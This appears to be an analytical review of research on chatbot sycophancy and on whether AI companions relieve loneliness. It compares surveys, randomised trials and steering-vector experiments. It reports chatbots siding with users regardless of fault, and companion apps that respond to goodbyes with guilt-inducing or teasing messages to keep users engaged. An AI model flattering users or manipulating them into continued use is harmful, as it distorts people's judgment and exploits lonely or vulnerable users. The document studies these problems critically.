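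An experiment by the psychologists Hall and Hart partly fills this gap. Lee (2026) reports in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more, but felt they had learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the agreeable one. This suggests that the approving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was realistic, but it doesn't suggest that the disapproving one was.

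The human standard is also open to dispute. Meng (2026), in the letter to *Science* *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions how to interpret them. In passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they flatter too. A friend, for example, would probably be gentler than a stranger on Reddit.

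Cheng and colleagues agree in their published response that no single human standard fits, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, sometimes all at once. They chose the judgments of people with no stake in the quarrel as their standard because users often see chatbots as neutral. They got similar results with paid online raters instead of Reddit users, and they say it remains unknown whether friends' judgments would be closer to the chatbots'. Their defence seems fair when a user asks a chatbot who was right, but it is weaker when the user wants sympathy and would have gone to a friend for it.

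The main results are also about what participants intended to do. Nobody checked whether they later rang the person they had quarrelled with. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants in the imagined quarrels wrote to the other person. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. But they were writing to someone who didn't exist, so apologising had no consequences for them.

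Being less willing to apologise is not always harmful. For the live chat, the researchers chose quarrels in which either side might have had a point, and no one judged who was right. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked others into apologies they didn't owe. A woman whose partner blames her for everything may need to hear that she did nothing wrong. Meng also warns that a less agreeable chatbot may seem less empathetic. The risk of too much agreement is most serious for people in crisis or with delusions, because a sycophantic chatbot may confirm their fears.

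### Has sycophancy fallen?

Measurements from 2026 don't show a general fall in sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, from 17 companies by counting how many points in each answer supported or opposed what the user was already inclined to do. It found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, and its two other measures showed no significant trend in either direction. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores for Google's models rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0.

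Anthropic's own tests of its Claude models show some improvement. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that on a later automated audit, scored from 1 to 10 (lower is better), Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60.

Anthropic also examined real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These figures are not comparable with the 51% in Cheng and colleagues' Reddit test, which used posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong by other users. Anthropic's figures also depend on its own automatic classifier.

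Researchers usually test chatbots through the interface for software developers, so most tests may miss what ordinary users see. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave the same Reddit quarrels to four models through that interface and through the public websites. They measured how often each model validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing of events, and sided with whoever told the story. The combined rate was higher on the website for ChatGPT (82% against 64%), Claude (64% against 45%) and Gemini (57% against 47%), but lower for DeepSeek (61% against 68%). Some of the behaviour they counted is ordinary politeness, since softening a criticism can be appropriate.

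To test whether chatbots side with the storyteller, the researchers gave each model 1,000 quarrels twice, told once by each party, and counted how often it cleared both. DeepSeek did so in 43% of cases on its website and 82% through the developer channel. ChatGPT cleared both parties more often on its website than through the developer channel, by 24 percentage points. The models had to rule for or against the storyteller, which could explain some of these results, since in some quarrels neither party is to blame. But it can't explain why the same quarrels got such different verdicts on the website and through the developer channel.

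The wording of a question also affects how much a chatbot takes the user's side. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, kept the situation the same and changed only how the user described it. Asking for reassurance or adding emotional pressure often made models more sycophantic, while framing the question from the opposing side tended to make them less so. This is a reason to ask a chatbot for the other side of a story.

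### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, when they know how it felt but not what came of it. The woman with the birthday dinner can press thumbs-up that evening, months before she learns whether her brother will come at Christmas. Her brother can't rate the conversation, though the advice affects him too. The Decoder describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations in which users at first gave good ratings even to some conversations that had undermined their ability to make their own decisions.

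A low rating doesn't show that a chatbot is honest either, since one that scolded everybody would be unpopular and no better at judging quarrels. Its verdict has to depend on what happened. Suppose that half of the people who ask about a quarrel were in the wrong, and that a chatbot clears 90% of those who were in the right and 51% of those who were in the wrong, the average in the Reddit test. Someone it clears has a 36% chance of having been in the wrong (0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.90)), down from 50% before asking. If it tells someone that she was wrong, the chance rises to 83% (0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.10)). Criticism from such a chatbot is therefore better evidence than its approval, although users are likely to rate the approval more highly.

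## Does talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Some people talk to a chatbot for company, and a single conversation can make them feel less lonely, at least for a while. But when researchers gave people a chatbot for two to four weeks, they did not find that the relief built up into a lasting improvement.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Newsday reports that 27% of Americans turn to chatbots with personal, emotional or social queries. The figure comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Washington Post journalists helped design, and is a share of adult internet users, not of all Americans. The survey counted people as "AI companion users" if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves, so the figure isn't limited to people seeking company.

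Rainie and Husser (2026) directed the survey and published its full tables. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults online, and the 1,000 who qualified as companion users answered the remaining questions. Of these, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 38% for personal advice, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% for companionship when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Companion users made up 27% of adult internet users, so about 5% of adult internet users had turned to a chatbot out of loneliness.

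On a different question in the same survey, the share was twice as high. About 10% of adult internet users, or 38% of companion users, agreed that they "sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Agreeing with a ready-made statement is easier than picking loneliness from a list of reasons, and the statement didn't specify a time period.

Other surveys asked about narrower or broader uses. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults uses them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, it is one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain before a month-long experiment (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). A third had used AI for companionship,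 social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Far fewer did so every week.

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, compared with 82% who had used it to look up information and 68% who had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

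| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University | US adult internet users | Any of seven uses, including amusement, in six months | 27% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users | Companionship when lonely, in six months | about 5% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support, ever | about 10% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults recruited online | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, in a year | 33% |
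| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults recruited online | The same, at least weekly | 8% |
| Gallup | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |

Gallup's figure is less reliable than its sample size suggests. In 14 of the 16 countries, respondents were reached online and not drawn at random from the population, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). The young people who used AI for company also generally weren't short of friends, since in the typical country 93% of all respondents had a close friend they saw in person. The most common rating for an AI companion was "medium" in most countries.

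Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than those who didn't. It warned that lonely people may turn to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both the loneliness and the AI use. Elon University found a similar pattern among companion users. 29% of the least sociable had used AI for company when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. This gap is unsurprising, because people who are seldom lonely have little occasion to use a chatbot that way.

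Users' own reports can't settle whether talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness either. In Elon University's survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and only 7% said it at times made them feel lonely. But in Gallup's survey, people who scrolled through their phones when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet scrolling short videos was the only online activity Gallup measured that was linked to lower life satisfaction after its researchers adjusted for other differences. The survey can't show that scrolling caused this, but something can feel helpful at the time without making anyone's life better. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether chatbots improve people's lives.

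### After a quarter of an hour

De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to an AI companion for about 15 minutes and rate their loneliness before and after. Their loneliness fell about as much as it did among people who talked to another person, and more than among people who watched YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. In another experiment, an AI companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

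The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. Unlike a video, a chatbot replies at once and asks about what someone has just written. But the human conversations in the experiment lasted only a quarter of an hour and were with someone the researchers had supplied. That is very different from an evening with an old friend, so the experiment can't show that a chatbot would relieve loneliness as well as a friend would.

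People also gave these ratings in the minutes before and after a conversation, so someone who reported feeling less lonely may have felt as lonely as ever a few hours later.

### Two weeks of texting

In a longer study, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 new university students to text a fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or write a line in a journal for two weeks. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and 2% among those who texted the chatbot.

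New students may grow less lonely over two weeks anyway as they meet people. Comparing the chatbot group with the journal group accounts for this, and for any benefit of writing something every day. The chatbot had no clear advantage over journaling.

Texting a peer may have worked because the peer was another new student, who could turn up at the same lecture, suggest lunch, or be lonely too and glad of a message. If so, the students gained an acquaintance as well as two weeks of texts, and better replies would not have made the chatbot as effective. The result is also specific to people surrounded by possible friends. Researchers can't so easily find a nearby peer for a housebound pensioner.

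### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal conversations, impersonal conversations or conversations on any subject they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

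The researchers found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text. That claim is no longer in the latest version, so news stories from early 2025 about the benefits of voice are out of date.

People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever version they had. This is the trial's most quoted finding, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised result. The trial randomly assigned who got a voice version, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer.

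Comparing people who were equally lonely at the start wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two participants have the same loneliness score on the first day, and one goes through a break-up in the second week. She will probably talk to the chatbot more that month and be lonelier at the end, even if the chatbot did her no harm or helped a little.

Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none. If every version had reduced loneliness by the same amount, comparing them would still have shown no difference.

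### Turning the warmth up and down

The fullest evidence on how a chatbot's manner affects people over a month comes from Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to vary how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how much it behaved in ways that build a bond. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, shares personal details about "itself" and shows a personal interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is cool and formal.

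The obvious method is to give the chatbot written instructions, but users can undo them by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the numbers inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns every fragment into a long list of numbers that the next layer works from. A steering vector is another list of the same length. If *h* is the model's list at a chosen layer and *v* is the steering vector, the next layer receives

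*h* + λ*v*

where λ is a number that the researchers set. With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual. A positive λ pushes its replies towards relationship-seeking, a negative λ pushes them away from it, and a larger value pushes harder.

To find *v*, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. A computer then adjusted *v* until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied *v* to Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose inner workings are open to outsiders, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

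In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations with the model at different settings of λ, the steering strength. As λ rose, they rated the model steadily more relationship-seeking and hardly less coherent. The steering also held up when simulated users asked the model to change its manner, for example to talk like a close friend. The steered model's score shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points.

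The trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery, because its warmer chatbots were probably more flattering too. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%, though the trial used a narrower range of λ.

The main trial ran in the spring of 2025. Participants talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which of the five settings each person got, whether they discussed their emotional lives or British government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

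| What people reported | Warm minus cold (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

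### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but wanting can continue when liking fades. Someone may keep reaching for a phone they enjoy less and less, and in severe addictions people pursue a drug that ruins their lives. Kirk and colleagues suspected that a warm chatbot might have a mild effect of this kind.

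People liked the warm chatbots less over time. In the first conversation, they rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging.

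Developers who tune chatbots using ratings of single conversations make them warmer than people would choose after a month, because those ratings measure warmth when its advantage is near 11 points.

The researchers measured wanting mainly through what they call separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots, though that difference was only just statistically significant.

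Novelty fades and attachment grows in happy marriages too, so these changes alone would not be worrying. Kirk and colleagues argue that people in a healthy relationship also come to feel better understood. Across all the chatbots, that feeling instead declined by 1.7 points a week, and it declined faster with the warmer ones.

The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking, however, because sadness at losing the chatbot isn't quite the same as an urge to go back to it. The rise in sadness also came mainly from the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily routine. Since 93% said they had enjoyed taking part, some of them may have been sorry that the study was ending.

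The researchers therefore also looked at what people did. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They had reported far more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points versus 36). But warm chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, because the coldest version also got many. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

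Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how each person's ratings changed. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of people and fell together in 18%. In 14%, liking rose but wanting did not. Another 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would join this last group for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed their feelings with a warm chatbot instead of policy with a cold one.

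"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. A person could fall into the group because her sadness rating rose slightly in the last week while her enjoyment fell a little. The researchers had no evidence that such people were neglecting friends, sleep or work, and four weeks at ten minutes a day is a short time for that to happen.

### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment, the sense of having a friend and the wish for future AI company all peaked around λ = 0.5, halfway between the ordinary model and the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that shows a lot of emotion, or talks about its childhood, may put people off in a similar way.

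To see where ordinary chatbots fall on this scale, the researchers sent 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score the replies out of 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by nearly one point a year. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, more than halfway from the ordinary Llama to the peak. Newer models may be more or less relationship-seeking.

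People get most attached to moderately friendly chatbots, which a rule against extravagant displays of affection would not cover. They may not even think of these chatbots as companions.

### No gain in health after a month

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and contact with family and friends. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into an emotional health score, which mostly reflected mood, anxiety and wellbeing, and a social health score, which reflected loneliness and social ties.

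Warm chatbots did no better than cold ones for emotional or social health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10). This null result is fairly informative, because even at the top of that range, warmth would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

People felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points, but the difference shrank over the month. The trial therefore found a short-term benefit similar to the one De Freitas and colleagues reported, but no long-term benefit.

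Participants who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed government policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Those who discussed their emotional lives also relied on the chatbot more and were more interested in future AI companionship. Participants were randomly assigned to topics, so the topic probably caused the difference. But we can't tell from this comparison whether talking about feelings worsened emotional health or talking about policy improved it.

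For comparison, the researchers used a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot once and returned about a month later. People who had discussed policy every weekday had better emotional health than this group, by about 0.09 SD. The paper's margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25, probably contains a misprint, because the estimate is almost at the bottom of that range. People who had discussed their feelings every weekday were no better or worse off than the single-conversation group. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people who spent a month having emotional conversations may have missed an opportunity without being directly harmed.

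That conclusion is less certain than the trial's other findings because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, though they recruited both from the same pool. Someone who signs up for a month of daily sessions may have a more settled life than someone who signs up for a single session, or may enjoy talking to chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for participants' health at the start, but that removes only part of such differences.

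The single-conversation group is more useful on its own, because its members were randomly assigned a warm or a cold chatbot and a subject to discuss. A month later, neither the chatbot's warmth nor the subject had affected people's health, and neither had clearly affected their wish for AI companionship. A single friendly conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect, and the stronger wish for AI company after a month of daily use probably took repeated conversations to develop.

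### How the results fit together

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt around the time of a conversation, while the longer trials measured loneliness as a lasting condition. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while without changing the lasting condition much. Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 10 points out of 100 for an hour. Averaged over a waking day of 16 hours, that is a fall of about 0.6 points. A questionnaire at the end of the month would be unlikely to detect it, though the hour of relief may still have been worthwhile.

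The studies also compared chatbots with different things. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot did better than a video, while Li and colleagues found that one did no better than a journal. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues mainly compared chatbots with other chatbots. Their trials are good evidence that making a chatbot speak aloud or act like a friend doesn't make people less lonely. But because neither team randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, the trials are poor evidence on whether a lonely person should use one.

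Study length alone probably can't explain the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues still found relief over a week, and Li and colleagues found no benefit from the chatbot after two. But students in Li and colleagues' experiment who talked with a person for just as long did become less lonely. A likelier explanation is that talking with a person can lead to something outside the conversation, while talking with a chatbot mostly leads to more conversations with the chatbot. Four weeks is too short to show whether people gradually see less of their friends, which researchers have begun to examine in year-long studies.

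All the long trials report averages, and most of their participants were not especially isolated. One respondent to Elon University's survey wrote, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions", and relied on AI for company. If one participant in ten were in that position and a warm chatbot improved their social health by 0.3 SD, a substantial gain, the overall average would rise by only 0.03 SD. Kirk and colleagues' trial could not have distinguished that from no effect.

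## What happens to people who keep turning to a chatbot for company?

The trials of chatbot company lasted a month at most, but many people use chatbots for company for far longer. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, half of whom had already used it for more than a year. Surveys that follow people over a year give fairly good evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots. They give weaker evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier, and any such effect looks small on average. Even so, some users describe a dependence they can't break, and several companion apps often respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or by hinting at something more to come.

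### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Surveys such as Gallup's find that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't. This could happen even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them talk to a chatbot every day, compared with a tenth of the others. Then 100 of the 180 daily users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the other 820 people (12%).

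Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people several times. Among people who were equally lonely in January, they can check whether those who used a chatbot more at that time were lonelier than the others by May. They can also check whether, among people who used a chatbot equally often in January, the lonelier ones were using it more by May. Either pattern can appear alone, or both can appear together.

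Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year to look for both patterns. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. "Social purposes" included asking for advice on life decisions as well as conversation and companionship. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use.

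Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. Their results on the effect of chatbots differed between the two measures.

| Question | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did lonelier people use chatbots more four months later? | Yes | Yes |
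| Were people who used chatbots more lonelier four months later? | Yes | No significant link |

The result in the first row is firmer because it doesn't depend on the measure. The second result has at least two possible explanations. Chatbot use may make people feel more isolated within a few months without much changing their friendships, and a broader, more stable measure would be slow to detect that. Alternatively, the result from the single question may be partly chance, since one answer is a noisier measure than many. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

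The Association for Psychological Science's coverage, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, was less careful. It says that even small increases in chatbot use "made a difference on measures of loneliness". That implies that chatbot use caused the difference, and only one of the two measures showed the link.

Knowing which change came first doesn't rule out a common cause either. If a woman's closest friend moves away, the move may lead her to start talking to a chatbot within weeks and to lose touch with the rest of their group months later.

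Folk and Dunn partly checked for this by asking about major events such as a relocation, a break-up or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people felt less socially connected after a break-up, but that none of these events was followed by more chatbot use. This makes the simplest version of the explanation less likely, though questions about major events can miss slower changes, such as a friendship gradually weakening.

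### Does time with a chatbot replace time with people?

If chatbots do make people lonelier, one likely reason is that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. But it may instead replace time spent watching television, or it could even lead to more time with people. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. Some said they had rehearsed conversations with the chatbot and grown more confident, while others said they had withdrawn from people.

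Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users again about a year later to see whether chatbots were displacing time with other people. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they treated them as companions, and how readily they shared personal things with them. They measured wellbeing with a six-item questionnaire. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people had spent with others in person each day over the past week.

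Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Whatever their main reason for using the app, people who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later. So people may come to use a chatbot for company without intending to.

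In the second survey, people who used chatbots more also spent less time with others and had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the difference in wellbeing could be explained by time with people. Someone whose use was 1 standard deviation (SD) more intensive than average spent 0.17 SD less time with people, and each SD less time with people went with about 0.14 SD lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 0.024 SD, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to the 49th.

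By the researchers' own estimates, lower in-person contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. Contact explained about 0.02 SD, and 0.05 to 0.06 SD remained after they allowed for it. The remainder was no longer statistically significant, but it was more than twice as large as the part that contact explained. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that lower contact "mainly explained" the links.

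The order of events is also unknown, because chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in this calculation all come from the second survey. Someone who loses his job will see less of his colleagues, feel worse and have more time for Character.AI. He would fit the displacement pattern even if the app hadn't replaced any of his time with people. The researchers didn't ask about time with people in the first survey, so they can tell that heavier users had less contact than lighter ones, but not whether anyone's contact had declined.

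Zhang and colleagues compared people's answers in two surveys a year apart. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. But after accounting for people's wellbeing at the start and their current use, the researchers found no clear link between chatbot use a year earlier and wellbeing.

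They also combined the first and second measures of use in different proportions, to approximate use at times between the two surveys. The link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first measure. This would be expected if unhappy people turn to chatbots, but also if only recent use did harm. A third survey would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

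The study also lost 743 of its original 1,182 participants, most of them because they had left the website used to recruit them. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower wellbeing than those who didn't. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can't fully adjust for the people who dropped out. The results are therefore least informative about the heaviest users, who are most at risk if displacement is real.

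Three of the six wellbeing items were about loneliness, belonging and support from other people. People who see others more often tend to score higher on these items, so part of the link between contact and "wellbeing" comes from how the questionnaire measures wellbeing.

None of this shows that displacement is harmless or rare, since a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Zhang and colleagues also point out that displacement would affect people other than the user. If a man tells a chatbot about his day instead of ringing his sister, she misses the call too, and a survey of chatbot users would not measure her loss.

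### Who seems to be most at risk?

An earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by the same team, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests that people with few friends may fare worst. Among users with small social networks, heavier use went with lower wellbeing, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the app, although heavier use had at first seemed to go with higher wellbeing. People who were more willing to share sensitive matters with a chatbot also had lower wellbeing.

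Zhang calls this kind of company a "social snack" that satisfies people briefly without meeting the underlying need. That may be right, but the team surveyed these people only once. Among people with few friends, the unhappiest may simply use Character.AI the most, and people with more troubles have more of them to share.

The survey is better evidence that people's stated reasons for using a chatbot are incomplete. Just under 12% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason, but slightly over half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "companion". In the chat histories that 244 respondents donated, more than 80% of sessions were mainly about seeking emotional or social support. Asking only for people's main reason would miss most of this use.

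Yuan and colleagues studied Reddit posts rather than survey answers. They compared posts by users of the companion app Replika from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were similar Reddit users who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and others who discussed no AI at all. Replika users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups did. They also wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion.

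The comparison groups help rule out changes that affected everyone on Reddit. But people may join a Replika forum because their lives are getting worse, and a forum where others discuss loneliness may encourage them to write about their own. Someone's first post may also come long after they first used the app. So Replika may have made some people lonelier, but other explanations fit these results about as well.

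### When does attachment become dependence?

People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they need it to manage their feelings, and they become distressed when it is unavailable or the rest of their life suffers. Being fond of a chatbot doesn't by itself count as dependence. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as an object to those who felt closely bonded to it. The bonded group felt the most cared for and connected, and had the lowest average loneliness, at 2.6 on a 7-point scale, compared with about 4 in the group that treated AI as an object.

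The bonded group had only about 30 people, and this was another single survey, so it can't show that closeness to an AI protects anyone from loneliness. Which group people belonged to accounted for 34% of the variation in how connected they felt through the AI, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Hours of use had no significant link with either. A strong bond and long hours of use are therefore both poor guides to whether someone is lonely.

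Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define overreliance by the kind of reliance rather than the amount, because nobody can say how many comforting conversations are too many. They propose that emotional reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, shuts other people out, or weakens the person's ability to run their own life. They also distinguish this behaviour from harm, since someone may rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed.

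The researchers listed 35 kinds of harm and 14 behaviours they considered relevant to overreliance. They then read 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and signs of harm appeared in 10.5%.

The two most common behaviours behind the 63.2% were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its "life as a spy". Many people do both without any trouble, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of these people relied too much on a chatbot. The more worrying behaviours were rare. In five conversations, people described the chatbot as uniquely able to meet their needs, and in five they said they had no need to talk to others. Only one conversation contained a sign that someone was returning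 compulsively.

Harm is also hard to judge from a transcript. Nguyen and colleagues counted negative feelings as harm if they arose from the conversation, but such feelings aren't always bad for a person. One woman felt bad after a chat made her realise she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests. They also listed "dependency" as a harm, so when they found emotional dependence alongside harm, they were sometimes counting much the same thing twice.

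Some cases are more troubling. One woman told her AI partner, Alaric, that she felt guilty for not giving it enough time, and complained that it no longer sent her poems and flowers. She had earlier credited it with keeping her alive. Another woman said that confiding in a chatbot about her boyfriend made her sad, because she felt she had nobody else. Neither case shows what the woman's life would have been like without the chatbot.

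Five conversations contained 61% of the messages in which the researchers marked one of the 14 behaviours. The transcripts can't show how such relationships develop, because most were short. Among the people whose files included dates, half had chat histories covering no more than a few hours.

### Is it an addiction?

Many users call their habit an addiction. Researchers often test that description against six signs proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

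- the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience);
- they use it to change their mood;
- they need more and more of it (tolerance);
- they feel distress without it (withdrawal);
- it damages their relationships or their work (conflict);
- they try to stop and start again (relapse).

Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that researchers found all six signs across 318 posts by teenagers. Many of the teenagers described chatbot use that began as helpful or harmless but became hard to stop, even when they wanted to. Finding all six signs across the posts doesn't show that any one teenager had all six. People who are happy with their chatbot also have less reason to write about quitting it.

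Chatbots that act as coaches or guardians may disrupt people's lives more than romantic ones do. In *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and picked out 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions. They sorted these by the role the chatbot played, such as soulmate, coach or guardian. Romantic partners were most often associated with mood change (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption of daily life came up more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

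One possible reason is that people follow a coach's advice in the rest of their lives, while a romantic chat may not affect anything beyond the conversation. Another is that people look for a coach when their lives are already going badly. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the signs from what people wrote, and nobody examined the writers. Mood change is also a weak sign by itself, because people also call a friend or play music to change their mood.

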